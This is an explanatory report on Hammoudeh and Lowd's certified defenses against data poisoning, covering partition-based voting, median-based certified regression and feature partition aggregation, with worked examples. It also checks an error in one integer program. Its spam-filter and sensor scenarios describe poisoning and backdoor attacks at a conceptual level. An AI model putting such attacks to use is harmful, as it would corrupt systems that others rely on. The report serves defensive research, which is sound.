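# Hammoudeh and Lowd's certified defenses against data poisoning and sparse attacks

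## What a poisoning certificate promises and how votes produce one

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters a machine learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes the predictions the attacker wants. A certified defense proves how many changes an attacker could make without breaking a given prediction. Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd, computer scientists at the University of Oregon, published two such defenses. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) covers models that predict a number, such as the price of a house, when an attacker can insert and delete training examples. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) covers attackers who control some of the features, the measurements that describe each example.

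The regression paper appeared at the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in 2023, and the feature paper at the AAAI conference in 2024. Both defenses are also chapters of Hammoudeh's doctoral dissertation, *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, which he completed in December 2023 with Lowd as committee chair. Hammoudeh developed the regression paper's method, ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript, while Lowd supervised, edited and proposed some of the supplementary experiments.

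### Attacks on a spam filter

A spammer might want to get one particular advertisement past a spam filter that learns from messages its users have marked as spam or legitimate. In an evasion attack, the spammer leaves the training data alone and rewords the advertisement until the filter passes it. In a poisoning attack, the spammer keeps the advertisement as it is, opens some accounts, marks similar messages as legitimate, and waits for the filter to retrain. A backdoor attack combines the two. The spammer plants training messages that contain an odd phrase, all marked legitimate, and later adds the phrase to the advertisement.

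Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) pointed out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker can plant examples in a system trained on user data by creating an account, whereas modifying existing records would first require a break-in. Some attackers want to raise a model's overall error rate, but the spammer here wants a single mistake. That is harder to spot because the filter's overall accuracy may barely change and the defender does not know which message to watch.

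Most defenses against these attacks are empirical. Researchers study known attacks and build countermeasures, such as discarding training examples that lie far from the rest of their class. These defenses come with no guarantee, and Hammoudeh notes that attackers can often adapt to them with very little effort. Steinhardt and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens and discarded points too far from the center of their class. They calculated that if the defender knew the true centers, no attack could push the test error above about 7%, even with poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data. But a real defender has to estimate the centers from data that already contain the poison. This lets the attacker shift them, and the error reached 40%. Testing the defense against more attacks would not provide a guarantee either, because the number of possible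 attacks is nearly limitless.

A certified defense provides a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size, even if the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the defense itself.

### What the certificate covers

Steinhardt and colleagues derived a guarantee about average loss over the test data. A filter with a low guaranteed error rate can still be wrong about the one message someone is worried about. A pointwise certificate instead applies to a single prediction, and its size can vary from one message to the next. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, trace this kind of certificate to work by Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020 on attackers who can only flip training labels.

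For the attacks in the regression paper, the certificate is a number R, called the certified robustness. An attacker can insert or delete up to R training examples, in any combination, without changing a classifier's predicted label or moving a regressor's prediction outside two bounds the user has chosen. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The defender computes R from the training set in hand, which may already contain poison. The proof establishes that every training set within R insertions and deletions of this one yields a model whose prediction has the certified property. If an attacker has already inserted at most R examples, deleting them would restore the clean set, so the proof covers the clean set too. The prediction of a model trained on the clean set would therefore also have the certified property, and the defender doesn't need to identify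 any poisoned examples to establish this.

This backward reading also explains why a weaker certificate that covers only deletions is useful. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that some attackers can add examples but not remove any, and deletions alone can undo such an attack.

The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker has inserted more than R examples. An attacker who has corrupted most of the training data could even produce a wrong label with a large R. So R is useful only alongside an outside judgment of how much tampering is plausible, such as how many accounts a spammer could have opened.

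A prediction can be certified as stable and still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme case of a learner that answers "negative" whatever its training data. No amount of poisoning can change its predictions, so it earns a certificate of any size, but it is wrong on every positive example. The paper constructs learners that certify correctness instead, but the guarantee depends on the true labeling rule belonging to a class of functions fixed in advance. Voting-based certificates don't need this condition, but they guarantee only stability. In experiments, where the right answers are available, researchers usually count a certificate only when the prediction is also correct. A deployed spam filter can't be checked this way as it runs, because the correct labels for new emails aren't available.

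### Deep partition aggregation

Both of Hammoudeh and Lowd's defenses build on deep partition aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) and presented at a conference in 2021. DPA produces a proof by training many ordinary classifiers, which can be deep neural networks, on separate data and counting their votes.

A fixed rule first splits the training examples into k disjoint blocks. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to blocks in turn, by order of arrival, inserting one example near the start would move every later example to a different block, and a single change could affect the whole ensemble.

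The defender then trains one classifier, called a submodel, on each block. The proof requires an untouched block to produce the same submodel every time, so training must be deterministic. Neural network training normally depends on random choices and the order of the data, so Levine and Feizi sort each block and fix the random seed.

Each submodel predicts a label for a new input, and the ensemble returns the most common one. Ties go to the label with the smaller index.

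Now insert or delete one training example. Only one block changes, so at most one submodel changes, and at most one vote. The most damaging thing that vote can do is move from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The certificate is therefore half the vote gap, rounded down, with a correction for ties. If $n_c$ submodels vote for the winning label $c$ and $n_{c'}$ for another label $c'$, then

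$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ equals 1 if the rival label would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose nine submodels classify the spammer's advertisement, and seven vote "spam" and two vote "legitimate". The gap is five votes, and half of that, rounded down, gives R = 2. If two votes flip, "spam" still wins 5 to 4. If a third flips, "legitimate" wins 5 to 4 and the advertisement gets through. Nine voters cannot tie between two labels, so the correction for ties makes no difference here. It matters with ten submodels voting 7 to 3 for "spam", because two flips produce a 5 to 5 tie. R is then 2 if "spam" wins ties and 1 if "legitimate" does.

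Levine and Feizi prove that one changed example can flip *at most* one vote. To get R from the vote count alone, they also assume the worst case, that it always can. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption, meaning that any single change to a submodel's training data may alter that submodel arbitrarily. In practice, a submodel trained on hundreds of messages may not change its vote when one more is added, and two poisoned messages that land in the same block can flip only one vote between them. The advertisement in the example might withstand ten changes, in which case the certificate of 2 would still be true but pessimistic. Part of the regression paper is an attempt to certify some of the robustness that this assumption misses.

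Pessimism is one drawback of the method. Another is that R can never exceed k/2, so a large certificate needs many submodels, each trained on very little data. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With 1,200 submodels, each trained on about 50 images, a typical submodel was right 77% of the time and the ensemble 96%. At least half the test images were correctly classified and certified against 448 insertions or deletions. With 3,000 submodels, the typical submodel's accuracy fell to 50%, but the ensemble still reached 93% and the median certificate rose to 509.

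Adding submodels worked less well on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of 50,000 small color photographs in ten classes. With 50 submodels, the ensemble had an accuracy of 70% and a median certificate of 9. Increasing the number to 250 lowered the accuracy to 56% and the certificate to 5. The maximum possible R was five times higher, but the submodels no longer agreed often enough to approach it.

By 2022 several groups had varied the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) let the submodels share some training data, which improved the certificates slightly. Jia and colleagues used no ensemble and instead counted the labels of the training examples closest to the input as votes. A later refinement, *Run-Off Election* (2023), adds a second round of voting between the two leading labels. None of these methods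 needs assumptions about how the data are distributed. In the SaTML talk on the regression paper, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) said that certified classifiers could guarantee 65% of MNIST predictions under 0.8% arbitrary poison and 16% of CIFAR-10 predictions under 0.1%. Those amounts of poison are small for attackers who can open accounts in bulk, but the guarantees were still far stronger than any available for regression.

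### What the existing certificates left out

DPA counts identical labels, but nine submodels predicting the price of a house may return nine different figures, with no most common answer and no gap to halve. Earlier certified regressors used other methods, each with its own limitations. Some guarantees held only if the data followed a linear relationship with Gaussian noise, or if the table of features had low rank, meaning that a few underlying factors account for most of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd object that such assumptions rarely hold and are hard to verify, and that the guarantee is void when they fail. Many of the methods also worked only for linear models. Jagielski and colleagues, in 2018, avoided assumptions about the data distribution, but they bounded the average error on the clean training data, which doesn't guarantee any individual prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead have the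 ensemble return its median prediction and count how many submodels' predictions fall on each side of a bound, which turns the problem back into a vote.

The other gap concerns sparse attacks, also called ℓ0 attacks, in which the attacker changes a limited number of features, each by any amount. Existing certified defenses against them covered changes to test inputs but not training data. The leading one, randomized ablation, repeatedly classifies an input with most of its features masked at random and takes the most frequent answer. Its guarantee holds with high probability.

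Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the problem with a network of sensors in which each feature comes from a different device. An attacker who takes over one sensor can falsify one number in every training example and every test input. Randomized ablation cannot certify anything here, because the training data are corrupt. DPA doesn't help either, because certificates against inserted and deleted examples typically cover less than 1% of the training set, and this attacker has altered all of it. DPA's proof also treats the test input as fixed, so it does not cover a change to even one of the input's features. Feature partition aggregation, the defense in the 2023 paper, relies on the fact that only one feature, a single column of the data, is false. It divides the columns among the submodels instead of the rows, so a captured sensor can corrupt at most one vote.

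## Certifying a regression prediction against poisoned training data

To certify a regression prediction with Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, the defender first chooses the bounds within which the prediction must stay. The model returns the median of several numerical votes, such as the prices that five submodels predict for the same house. To certify an upper bound, the defender replaces each vote with a label that records whether it is within the bound or beyond it, then passes these labels to an existing certifier for voting-based classifiers, such as the one in DPA.

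The paper's running example has votes of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and an upper bound of 5.4. The values could be house prices in hundreds of thousands of dollars. The median vote is 4. Four votes are within the bound and one is above it, a gap of three. DPA's formula halves this gap and rounds down, so R = 1.

A lower bound works the same way after reversing the sign of every number. With bounds on both sides, the defender computes a certificate for each and keeps the smaller one. Suppose the user adds a lower bound of 2.5. Four votes lie above it, so that side also has R = 1, and so does the whole prediction. The sides are certified separately because an attacker has to push the median out through one or the other, and the vote of 2 still counts against any attempt to raise it. Counting only the three votes between the bounds, a bare majority, would wrongly give R = 0.

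### Why the median works

A certificate of this kind is impossible if the model returns the mean. An attacker who controls a single vote could change the 6 to 1,000, which would raise the mean from 4 to 202.8, and a larger number would raise it further. The median would still be 4. Using the median loses little accuracy in most cases. When Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two without any attack, the median did at least as well in 15 of 20 setups, although the mean was 8.6 percentage points better for nearest neighbors on a weather dataset.

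Replacing each numerical vote with a label for whether it is within the bound doesn't weaken the certificate, as long as the number of votes is odd and fixed. The median of five votes is at most 5.4 exactly when at least three of them are at most 5.4. An attacker who moves the median past the bound therefore also changes the majority class, and vice versa. The paper's Lemma 6 states this as an equality between certificates. The formulas use only the total number of votes and the number within the bound, and relabeling the votes changes neither. Any voting-based certifier for two classes, including future ones, can therefore certify regression.

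### Counting the changes

The size of the certificate depends on what one change to the training data does to the votes. Let $T$ be the number of votes and $w$ the number within the bound. If each change replaces one vote with an arbitrary number and $T$ is odd, Lemma 3 gives

$$R = w - \left\lceil \frac{T}{2} \right\rceil$$

In the example, this is 4 − 3 = 1. The attacker's best move is to replace the 2 with a very large value, which leaves 3, 4, 5, 6 and the new vote, with a median of 5. After a second replacement, only 4 and 5 are within the bound, and the median is 6.

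In other models a change adds a vote or removes one. Lemma 4 then gives

$$R = 2w - T - 1$$

which is 2 in the example. Two enormous new votes raise the median only to 5, and so does deleting the 2 and the 3. The certificate is twice as large because a replacement amounts to a deletion and an insertion together.

Lemma 4 can understate the true tolerance by one. A third insertion makes the number of votes even, so the median becomes 5.5, the midpoint of 5 and 6. That breaks a bound of 5.4 but not one of 5.6. The equality in Lemma 6 therefore holds only between formulas here, and the formula ignores a detail present in the original numbers. Hammoudeh and Lowd give a corrected version in an appendix but keep the simpler one in the main text.

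Lemma 5 covers votes that take more than one change to replace. Suppose the votes 2 to 6 cost 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 changes respectively. The attacker has to replace two of the four votes within the bound, and the cheapest two cost 3 + 4 = 7. A budget of 6 is not enough, so R = 6. In general, if $r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots$ are the costs of the votes within the bound, in ascending order, then

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{w - \lceil T/2 \rceil + 1} r_{(i)} - 1$$

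The lemma as printed uses the total number of votes where this formula has $w$. In the example, that would sum three terms and give 11, which is wrong. The proof and the paper's own example use $w$.

### Where the votes come from

The simplest source of votes is the training data. To value a house, *k*-nearest-neighbors certified regression (kNN-CR) finds the *k* most similar houses in the training set and returns their median price. Because *k* is fixed, a planted house that enters the neighborhood pushes another one out, and Lemma 3 applies if *k* is odd. The method needs no training, and a large neighborhood allows a large certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd set *k* to about half the training set in their experiments, so R could reach about a quarter of it. But the median price of so many houses is a crude estimate of what a particular house is worth.

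A neighborhood can also consist of every training example in a region, such as all houses within a given distance of the one in question. A planted house then adds a vote without removing another, so Lemma 4 applies and the certificate doubles for the same votes. Jia and colleagues missed this gain because they used their nearest-neighbor formula for regions as well. But a house with few close matches has few votes, so it cannot get a large certificate. The regions must also be independent of the training data, or an attacker could redraw them. This method has no acronym in the paper and does not appear in the experiments.

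Nearest-neighbor methods predict poorly on many problems. Partitioned certified regression (PCR) instead uses DPA's design, with regressors in place of classifiers and the median in place of the most common label. One changed example can alter only one submodel, so Lemma 3 applies again. For two classes and an odd number of submodels, PCR and DPA give identical certificates. The defender can use whichever type of model predicts best, but each submodel trains on only a small part of the data.

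### Submodels that withstand more than one change

PCR keeps DPA's unit-cost assumption that any change to a block can alter its submodel arbitrarily. Weighted partitioned certified regression (W-PCR) drops this assumption. For each submodel within the bound, the defender calculates how many changes would push its prediction beyond the bound, and then applies Lemma 5. The certificate is never smaller than PCR's, because each of these submodels requires at least one change.

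It is hard to find how many training-data changes each submodel can withstand. This number is known for nearest-neighbor submodels, but an ensemble of them withstands fewer changes than a single nearest-neighbor model trained on all the data. If the single model withstands $R$ changes, each of $T$ submodels trained on separate blocks of the data withstands roughly $R/T$. An attacker has to defeat only about half of the submodels, so the ensemble withstands about $R/2$ changes.

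Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no efficient method for other kinds of model, so they used retraining. Suppose a submodel trains on 100 house sales. The defender trains it once on all 100 and then 100 more times, leaving out a different sale each time. If all 101 versions predict a price within the bound, no single deletion can push the submodel's prediction beyond it, so an attacker would need at least 2 deletions. To show that an attacker would need at least 3, the defender would also have to leave out every pair of sales, which means training another 4,950 models. The experiments did not try to establish a minimum above 2.

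It can help a good deal if a submodel takes even two deletions to defeat. If this held for every submodel within the bound in the running example, the attacker would need four deletions to defeat two submodels, and R would rise from 1 to 3. Doubling the number of submodels could have a similar effect under the unit-cost assumption, but each would then have half as much data, whereas leave-one-out retraining removes only one example at a time.

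W-PCR certificates based on this method cover only deletions, because retraining without a sale doesn't show the effect of adding one. A submodel that withstands any single deletion might still fail if an attacker adds one sale at an extreme price.

That is enough against an attacker who has only planted examples, but not against one who has also suppressed genuine sales or altered their prices, since undoing those changes requires insertions. The certificate also doesn't cover sales planted later, so the defender would have to retrain on the new data and certify the prediction again. Against attacks that mix insertions and deletions, the defender can use the smaller PCR certificate, which the same submodels provide.

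### Submodels that share training data

Overlapping certified regression (OCR) adapts the classifier from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. The defender splits the training set into small blocks and gives each block to several submodels. The defender needs several times as many submodels as in PCR to keep each submodel's share of the data the same (5 to 17 times as many in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments).

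When submodels share training data, one changed example can affect several of them, but the attacker can't freely choose which submodels are affected together. Some of them may already predict values beyond the bound, and changing those doesn't help the attacker. Certificates can therefore be larger than when submodels train on separate data.

They are also much harder to compute. In PCR the defender only has to count votes, but here the defender has to find the smallest set of blocks that reaches a required number of submodels. This is a version of partial set cover, the problem of covering a given number of elements with as few overlapping sets as possible. Partial set cover is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that any partial set cover problem can be rewritten as a certification problem, so a fast, exact certifier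 would also solve partial set cover quickly.

A greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the block that reaches the most remaining submodels, is fast but not always right. To turn its answer into a guarantee, the defender has to divide it by a safety factor, and this usually cancels the gain from sharing data. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints:

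$$\min \; \sum_j \omega_j - \sigma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t \delta_t \ge w - \left\lceil \frac{T}{2} \right\rceil + \sigma, \qquad r_t\,\delta_t \le \sum_{j \in D_t} \omega_j$$

Here $\omega_j$ is the number of changes the attacker makes to block $j$, and $D_t$ is the set of blocks on which submodel $t$ trains. The variable $\delta_t$ is 1 if the attacker pushes submodel $t$ beyond the bound and 0 otherwise, and the sum over $t$ includes only submodels that start within the bound. The last constraint allows $\delta_t$ to be 1 only if the submodel's blocks receive at least $r_t$ changes in total. The constant $\sigma$ is 0 if every $r_t$ is 1, as in OCR, and 1 if any $r_t$ is larger, which gives the weighted version, W-OCR. When the $r_t$ values come from leave-one-out retraining, W-OCR covers only deletions, like W-PCR.

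Commercial solvers often find the minimum within seconds. If the solver runs out of time, the defender has to use its proven lower bound on the minimum, because the smallest attack found so far may not be the smallest possible, and using it could overstate R.

### An error in the unit-cost program

The integer program for OCR can return a certificate that is too large by one. The check that follows is this report's own.

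In an example with three submodels, all three predict a price within the bound, and two of them share a block. With unit costs, $w - \lceil T/2 \rceil$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so the program computes the fewest changes that push one submodel beyond the bound. That number is one, and the program returns R = 1. But one change to the shared block can push two submodels beyond the bound, which moves the median beyond it too. If each submodel predicts the average price in its training data, for example, a single planted sale in the shared block at a high enough price makes the certificate false, so the correct value is R = 0.

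The error comes from the threshold. The paper treats $w - \lceil T/2 \rceil$ changed submodels as enough to move the median, but Lemma 3 proves that this many are safe and that the attacker needs one more. With separate training data, the error would do no harm, because changing each additional submodel requires exactly one additional change to the data. When submodels share data, the attacker may be able to change the additional submodel without changing any more data. The counting method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* avoids the problem by including every submodel that a changed block can flip. In the example, two flipped votes would narrow a gap of three by four, so that method gives 0.

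The overcount is at most one. If the program returns C, then C changes are enough to push $w - \lceil T/2 \rceil$ submodels beyond the bound, and one more change can always push another submodel beyond it. The attacker needs either C or C + 1 changes to move the median, so the correct certificate is C − 1 or C.

With $\sigma = 1$, the program requires the additional submodel and then subtracts one change from the total, which gives the correct answer of 0 in the example. W-OCR avoids the overcount whenever at least one submodel takes more than one change to corrupt. Otherwise, $\sigma$ is 0 and the overcount remains. Always setting $\sigma$ to 1 would fix both versions.

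Hammoudeh and Lowd noticed that W-OCR sometimes certifies one change fewer than OCR. In an appendix, they explain that this happens when the attack needing the fewest changes can reach one submodel more than the threshold requires, and they attribute the gap to looseness in W-OCR. They add that these cases are rare and occur almost exclusively in small ensembles. For unit costs, however, these are exactly the cases in which OCR's certificate is too large. Hammoudeh's dissertation repeats the threshold and the program without a correction.

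### Practical mistakes that void a certificate

The ensemble certificates are valid only if a changed example affects no submodels except those that train on its block. Random training breaks this condition, so the defender has to fix each submodel's seed, though the seeds can differ. Levine and Feizi use each block's number as its seed, because different seeds make the submodels less likely to share mistakes. Leave-one-out retraining also needs fixed seeds, because otherwise the defender would have to repeat it for every possible seed.

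Standardizing the features is a less obvious mistake. It usually means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the whole training set. One planted house with an enormous floor area would shift these statistics and so change the inputs to every submodel. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore did not standardize their ensembles' features. They did add features such as a house's total floor area, which is safe because it depends only on that house's own record.

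For kNN-CR, Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled each feature to between 0 and 1, since otherwise the feature with the largest numbers would dominate the distances. They acknowledge that this implicitly limits the attacker to inserting examples within the original range of the data. Deletions can also be a problem if the range comes from the training set, because removing the largest house would change the scale for all the others. A range fixed in advance, such as that of pixel values, avoids both problems.

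The same reasoning applies to model settings. The proofs compare ensembles with identical settings, so tuning those settings on data that an attacker could have poisoned could let the attacker influence every submodel.

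## Certifying a prediction when some features are corrupted

Suppose the sensor network in Hammoudeh and Lowd's example runs along a pipeline, and a model uses the readings to classify the pipeline as normal, leaking or blocked. Each row of the training table records a past moment, each column holds one sensor's readings, and the labels come from an engineer's inspections. An attacker who takes over one pressure gauge can falsify its whole column, as well as the reading it later sends for a new prediction. Every row then contains a false value, although all the false values are in the same column.

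The certificate for this situation counts features. A prediction has certified feature robustness r if it stays the same whenever the attacker corrupts at most r features, in the training data, the test input or both. If $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ are the sets of features corrupted in each place, the guarantee holds as long as

$$|A_{\text{train}} \cup A_{\text{test}}| \le r$$

Because this is a union, a feature corrupted in both places counts once. An attacker who falsifies sensors 3 and 7 in the training data and sensors 7 and 9 in the new input has corrupted three features. The count is the same whether the attacker alters one reading from a sensor or all of them, and regardless of how much each reading changes. The same r therefore covers evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks.

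The certificate does not cover inserted or deleted training examples. A single inserted row adds a value to every column, so it complements DPA's certificate but can't replace it.

### Randomized ablation

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced randomized ablation, which labels randomly masked copies of an input and takes a vote among the labels. If an attacker has corrupted only a few features, many copies have all of those features masked, so their labels don't change.

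Suppose the input has $d$ features, each copy keeps $e$ of them, and the attacker has corrupted $\rho$. The probability that a copy contains at least one corrupted feature is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{e} \Big/ \binom{d}{e}$$

The corruption can change any label's share of the copies by at most $\Delta$, so the prediction is safe if the winning label's share exceeds one half by more than $\Delta$. For example, if each copy of a 784-pixel handwritten digit keeps 45 pixels, eight corrupted pixels would affect about 38% of the copies, so the winning label needs a share above about 88%. Keeping fewer pixels lowers $\Delta$ but makes each copy harder to classify.

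There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the defender has to estimate the share from a random sample. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies to bound the share at 95% confidence. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved the calculation. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their defense with this improved version, using 100,000 copies for each prediction and allowing a failure probability of 0.01%.

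The proof compares two inputs to the same trained classifier, so it covers only evasion attacks. The classifier also has to train on masked data, which generally rules out decision trees, even though they often work very well on tabular data.

### Dividing the columns

Feature partition aggregation (FPA) divides the features into disjoint sets, with no need for random masks, and trains one submodel on each set. Each submodel trains on all the rows and labels but uses only the features in its own set, both in training and when predicting on a new input. The ensemble returns the label with the most votes.

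A corrupted feature belongs to one set, so it can change at most one vote, whether the attacker corrupts it in the training data, in the new input or in both. As in DPA, this requires deterministic training, and the certificate is half the vote gap. If $n_y$ submodels vote for label $y$, the gap between two labels, with the correction for ties, is

$$\text{gap}(y, y') = n_y - n_{y'} - \mathbb{1}[y' < y]$$

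Theorem 3 then gives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{gap}(y_1, y_2)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $y_1$ is the winning label and $y_2$ the runner-up. The guarantee is deterministic, and the defender evaluates each submodel only once, which generally means fewer than 200 evaluations. The submodels can be of any type, including decision trees.

Standardizing the features can void a DPA certificate, but it is harmless when the columns are divided instead of the rows, because each feature's mean and standard deviation depend only on its own column. A feature computed from several columns, such as a house's total floor area, becomes risky. If the total and the first-floor area go to different submodels, an attacker who falsifies the first-floor area can change two votes.

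A similar problem arises if one device supplies several columns, because the certificate counts columns. To count captured devices instead, the defender should give all of a device's columns to the same submodel. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this for color images by treating a pixel's three color values as one feature.

### Run-off elections

Suppose ten submodels classify the pipeline. Five vote "normal" (label 0), three vote "leaking" (label 1) and two vote "blocked" (label 2). The gap between the top two labels is two votes, so r = 1. If the attacker flips one vote from "normal" to "leaking", the two labels tie at four each, and "normal" wins because it has the smaller index. If the attacker flips two, "leaking" wins 5 to 3.

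This calculation ignores the two submodels that voted "blocked". Suppose both score "normal" above "leaking", and the three that voted "leaking" score "normal" above "blocked". *Run-Off Election* uses such scores to hold a second round, and Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the method to FPA. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Here "normal" beats "leaking" 7 to 3.

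The attacker can now defeat "normal" in two ways. One is to make another label win the second round. "Leaking" has already qualified and trails by four votes, so "normal" can withstand two corrupted features. "Blocked" would first have to displace "leaking" from the second round, which takes only one flipped vote, and then beat "normal", which it trails 8 to 2. That gap of six withstands three corrupted features. The attacker has to clear both hurdles, so the harder one determines the certificate for "blocked". Since the attacker can choose the label, the certificate for this kind of attack is the smaller of 2 and 3. In general it is

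$$r_A = \min_{y \ne y^*} \max\left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{\text{gap}(\tilde{y}, y)}{2} \right\rfloor, \left\lfloor \frac{\text{gap}_2(y^*, y)}{2} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

where $y^*$ is the winner of the run-off, $\tilde{y}$ is the other label in the second round, and $\text{gap}_2$ is the gap when every submodel chooses between just two labels.

The attacker could also keep "normal" out of the second round by putting both rivals ahead of it in the first. It leads "leaking" by two votes and "blocked" by three. Each vote that moves from "normal" to one rival narrows that lead by two and the other by one. The number of changes that "normal" can withstand follows from a recursion on the two leads:

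$$D[a, b] = 1 + \min\{D[a-2,\, b-1],\; D[a-1,\, b-2]\}$$

The recursion stops with a value of 0 when the larger lead is at most 1, because one more change can then put both rivals ahead. The exception is $D[1,1]$, which equals 1, since one change leaves "normal" still ahead of one rival on the tie-break. In the example,

$$D[2, 3] = 1 + \min\{D[0, 2],\; D[1, 1]\} = 1 + \min\{1, 1\} = 2$$

The defender repeats this for every pair of rivals and takes the smallest result, $r_B$. By Theorem 4, the run-off certificate is the smaller of $r_A$ and $r_B$, which is 2 here. Counting the votes directly gives the same result. Two flipped votes can bring "leaking" to a 5 to 5 tie in the second round, but "normal" wins the tie-break, so "leaking" needs a third flipped vote to win.

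The stopping rule in the supplement uses the smaller lead instead of the larger one. That would set $D[0,2]$ to 0 and reduce the certificate in the example to 1, which is still correct but lower than necessary. The main text of Hammoudeh and Lowd's published paper and the proof in the supplement both use the larger lead.

Run-offs require no extra training. They raised certified accuracy, the share of test predictions that are both correct and certified against corruption of a given size, by up to 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10. In *Run-Off Election*, the second round slightly lowered accuracy without an attack, because it counts votes from submodels whose scores may be unreliable. Run-offs did not always lower FPA's accuracy. With 60 submodels on MNIST, they raised it from 83.5% to 87.2%.

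With only two labels, both always reach the second round, so a run-off gives the same result as a simple vote. Run-offs therefore don't help with regression, which FPA handles with the median method from Hammoudeh and Lowd's earlier paper. The formula for PCR still applies, but the result is now a number of corrupted features instead of changed training examples.

### Choosing which features go together

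Theorems 3 and 4 hold for any division of the features, but the size of the certificates depends heavily on the division chosen. A submodel that votes wrongly cancels out one that votes correctly, so each set of features should contain enough information for a good prediction on its own.

Any division of the features loses some information. For example, a leak might show up only as a difference in pressure between two gauges. If the gauges belong to different sets, no submodel can calculate that difference, and counting votes doesn't recover it. Randomly dividing the features into ten equal sets separates about nine in ten pairs. Adding submodels raises the maximum possible certificate but separates more pairs.

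For tabular data, Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend random feature sets of equal size unless the defender knows something useful about the features. On the weather dataset, regularly spaced sets had no consistent advantage, doing better than random sets with 11 submodels but worse with 21.

For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels row by row and assign them to the submodels in turn, so each submodel gets pixels spread evenly across the picture. They call this strided partitioning. Neighboring pixels contain much of the same information, so a submodel gets more information from scattered pixels than from a cluster. Giving each submodel a compact patch worked much worse than random assignment, partly because many patches missed the center of the image, where the object usually is.

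The spacing can still divide the pixels poorly. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so with 32 submodels, each would get a single column of pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd left particularly poor choices like this out of their tables of median certificates.

They also tested overlapping sets, following the design of finite aggregation. For an ensemble comparable to one with 25 ordinary submodels, they trained up to 1,000 submodels, each on about 41 pixels as before, and gave each pixel to about 40 of them. One corrupted pixel can then change about 40 votes. Finding the exact certificate is NP-hard in general, so they used a lower bound. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for simple voting.

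| Corrupted pixels | Random sets | Overlapping sets | Strided sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 53.0 |
| 12 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 25.0 |

Overlapping sets beat random ones at first but fell behind at 12 pixels, where the lower bound is probably too loose. Strided sets were better throughout and needed only 25 submodels. Across all certificate sizes, the largest gain from striding over random sets was 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. The advantage shrank as each submodel used a smaller share of the image. With 115 submodels on CIFAR-10, it was at most 5.8 points. On MNIST, overlapping sets were slightly ahead of strided ones for small certificates, and with 80 submodels random sets also beat strided ones at one corrupted pixel, 72.2% to 68.0%.

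Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest dividing the features in whichever way performs best on validation data, which they say need not be clean. But their theorems compare ensembles that divide the features in the same way. If an attacker can influence the choice of division by corrupting the validation data, one corrupted column might change every set of features, and the certificate would no longer apply.

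### The assumption that labels are clean

FPA's main weakness is that every submodel trains on the same labels. In the worst case, a single flipped label could change every vote, so the basic certificate assumes that the attacker cannot alter any training labels. This assumption may be reasonable for the pipeline, where an engineer provides the labels and the attacker controls only sensors. It would fail for a spam filter that learns from which emails its users mark as spam.

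An attacker who can flip labels as well as change features is more dangerous to a defender than one who can only change features, and the basic certificate does not cover label flips. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that earlier work commonly regards attacks that leave the labels alone as the stronger threat. Those attacks are more impressive because they succeed with fewer capabilities.

An appendix describes two repairs. The simpler one divides both the rows and the columns among the submodels. A flipped label then affects only the submodel that trains on its row, and the usual formula gives a certificate for features and labels together. A certificate of 2 covers two corrupted features, two flipped labels, or one of each. However, this method leaves much of the data unused. With ten submodels and a table of 1,000 rows and 100 columns, each submodel would train on 100 rows and 10 columns,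 so the ensemble would use only a tenth of the table.

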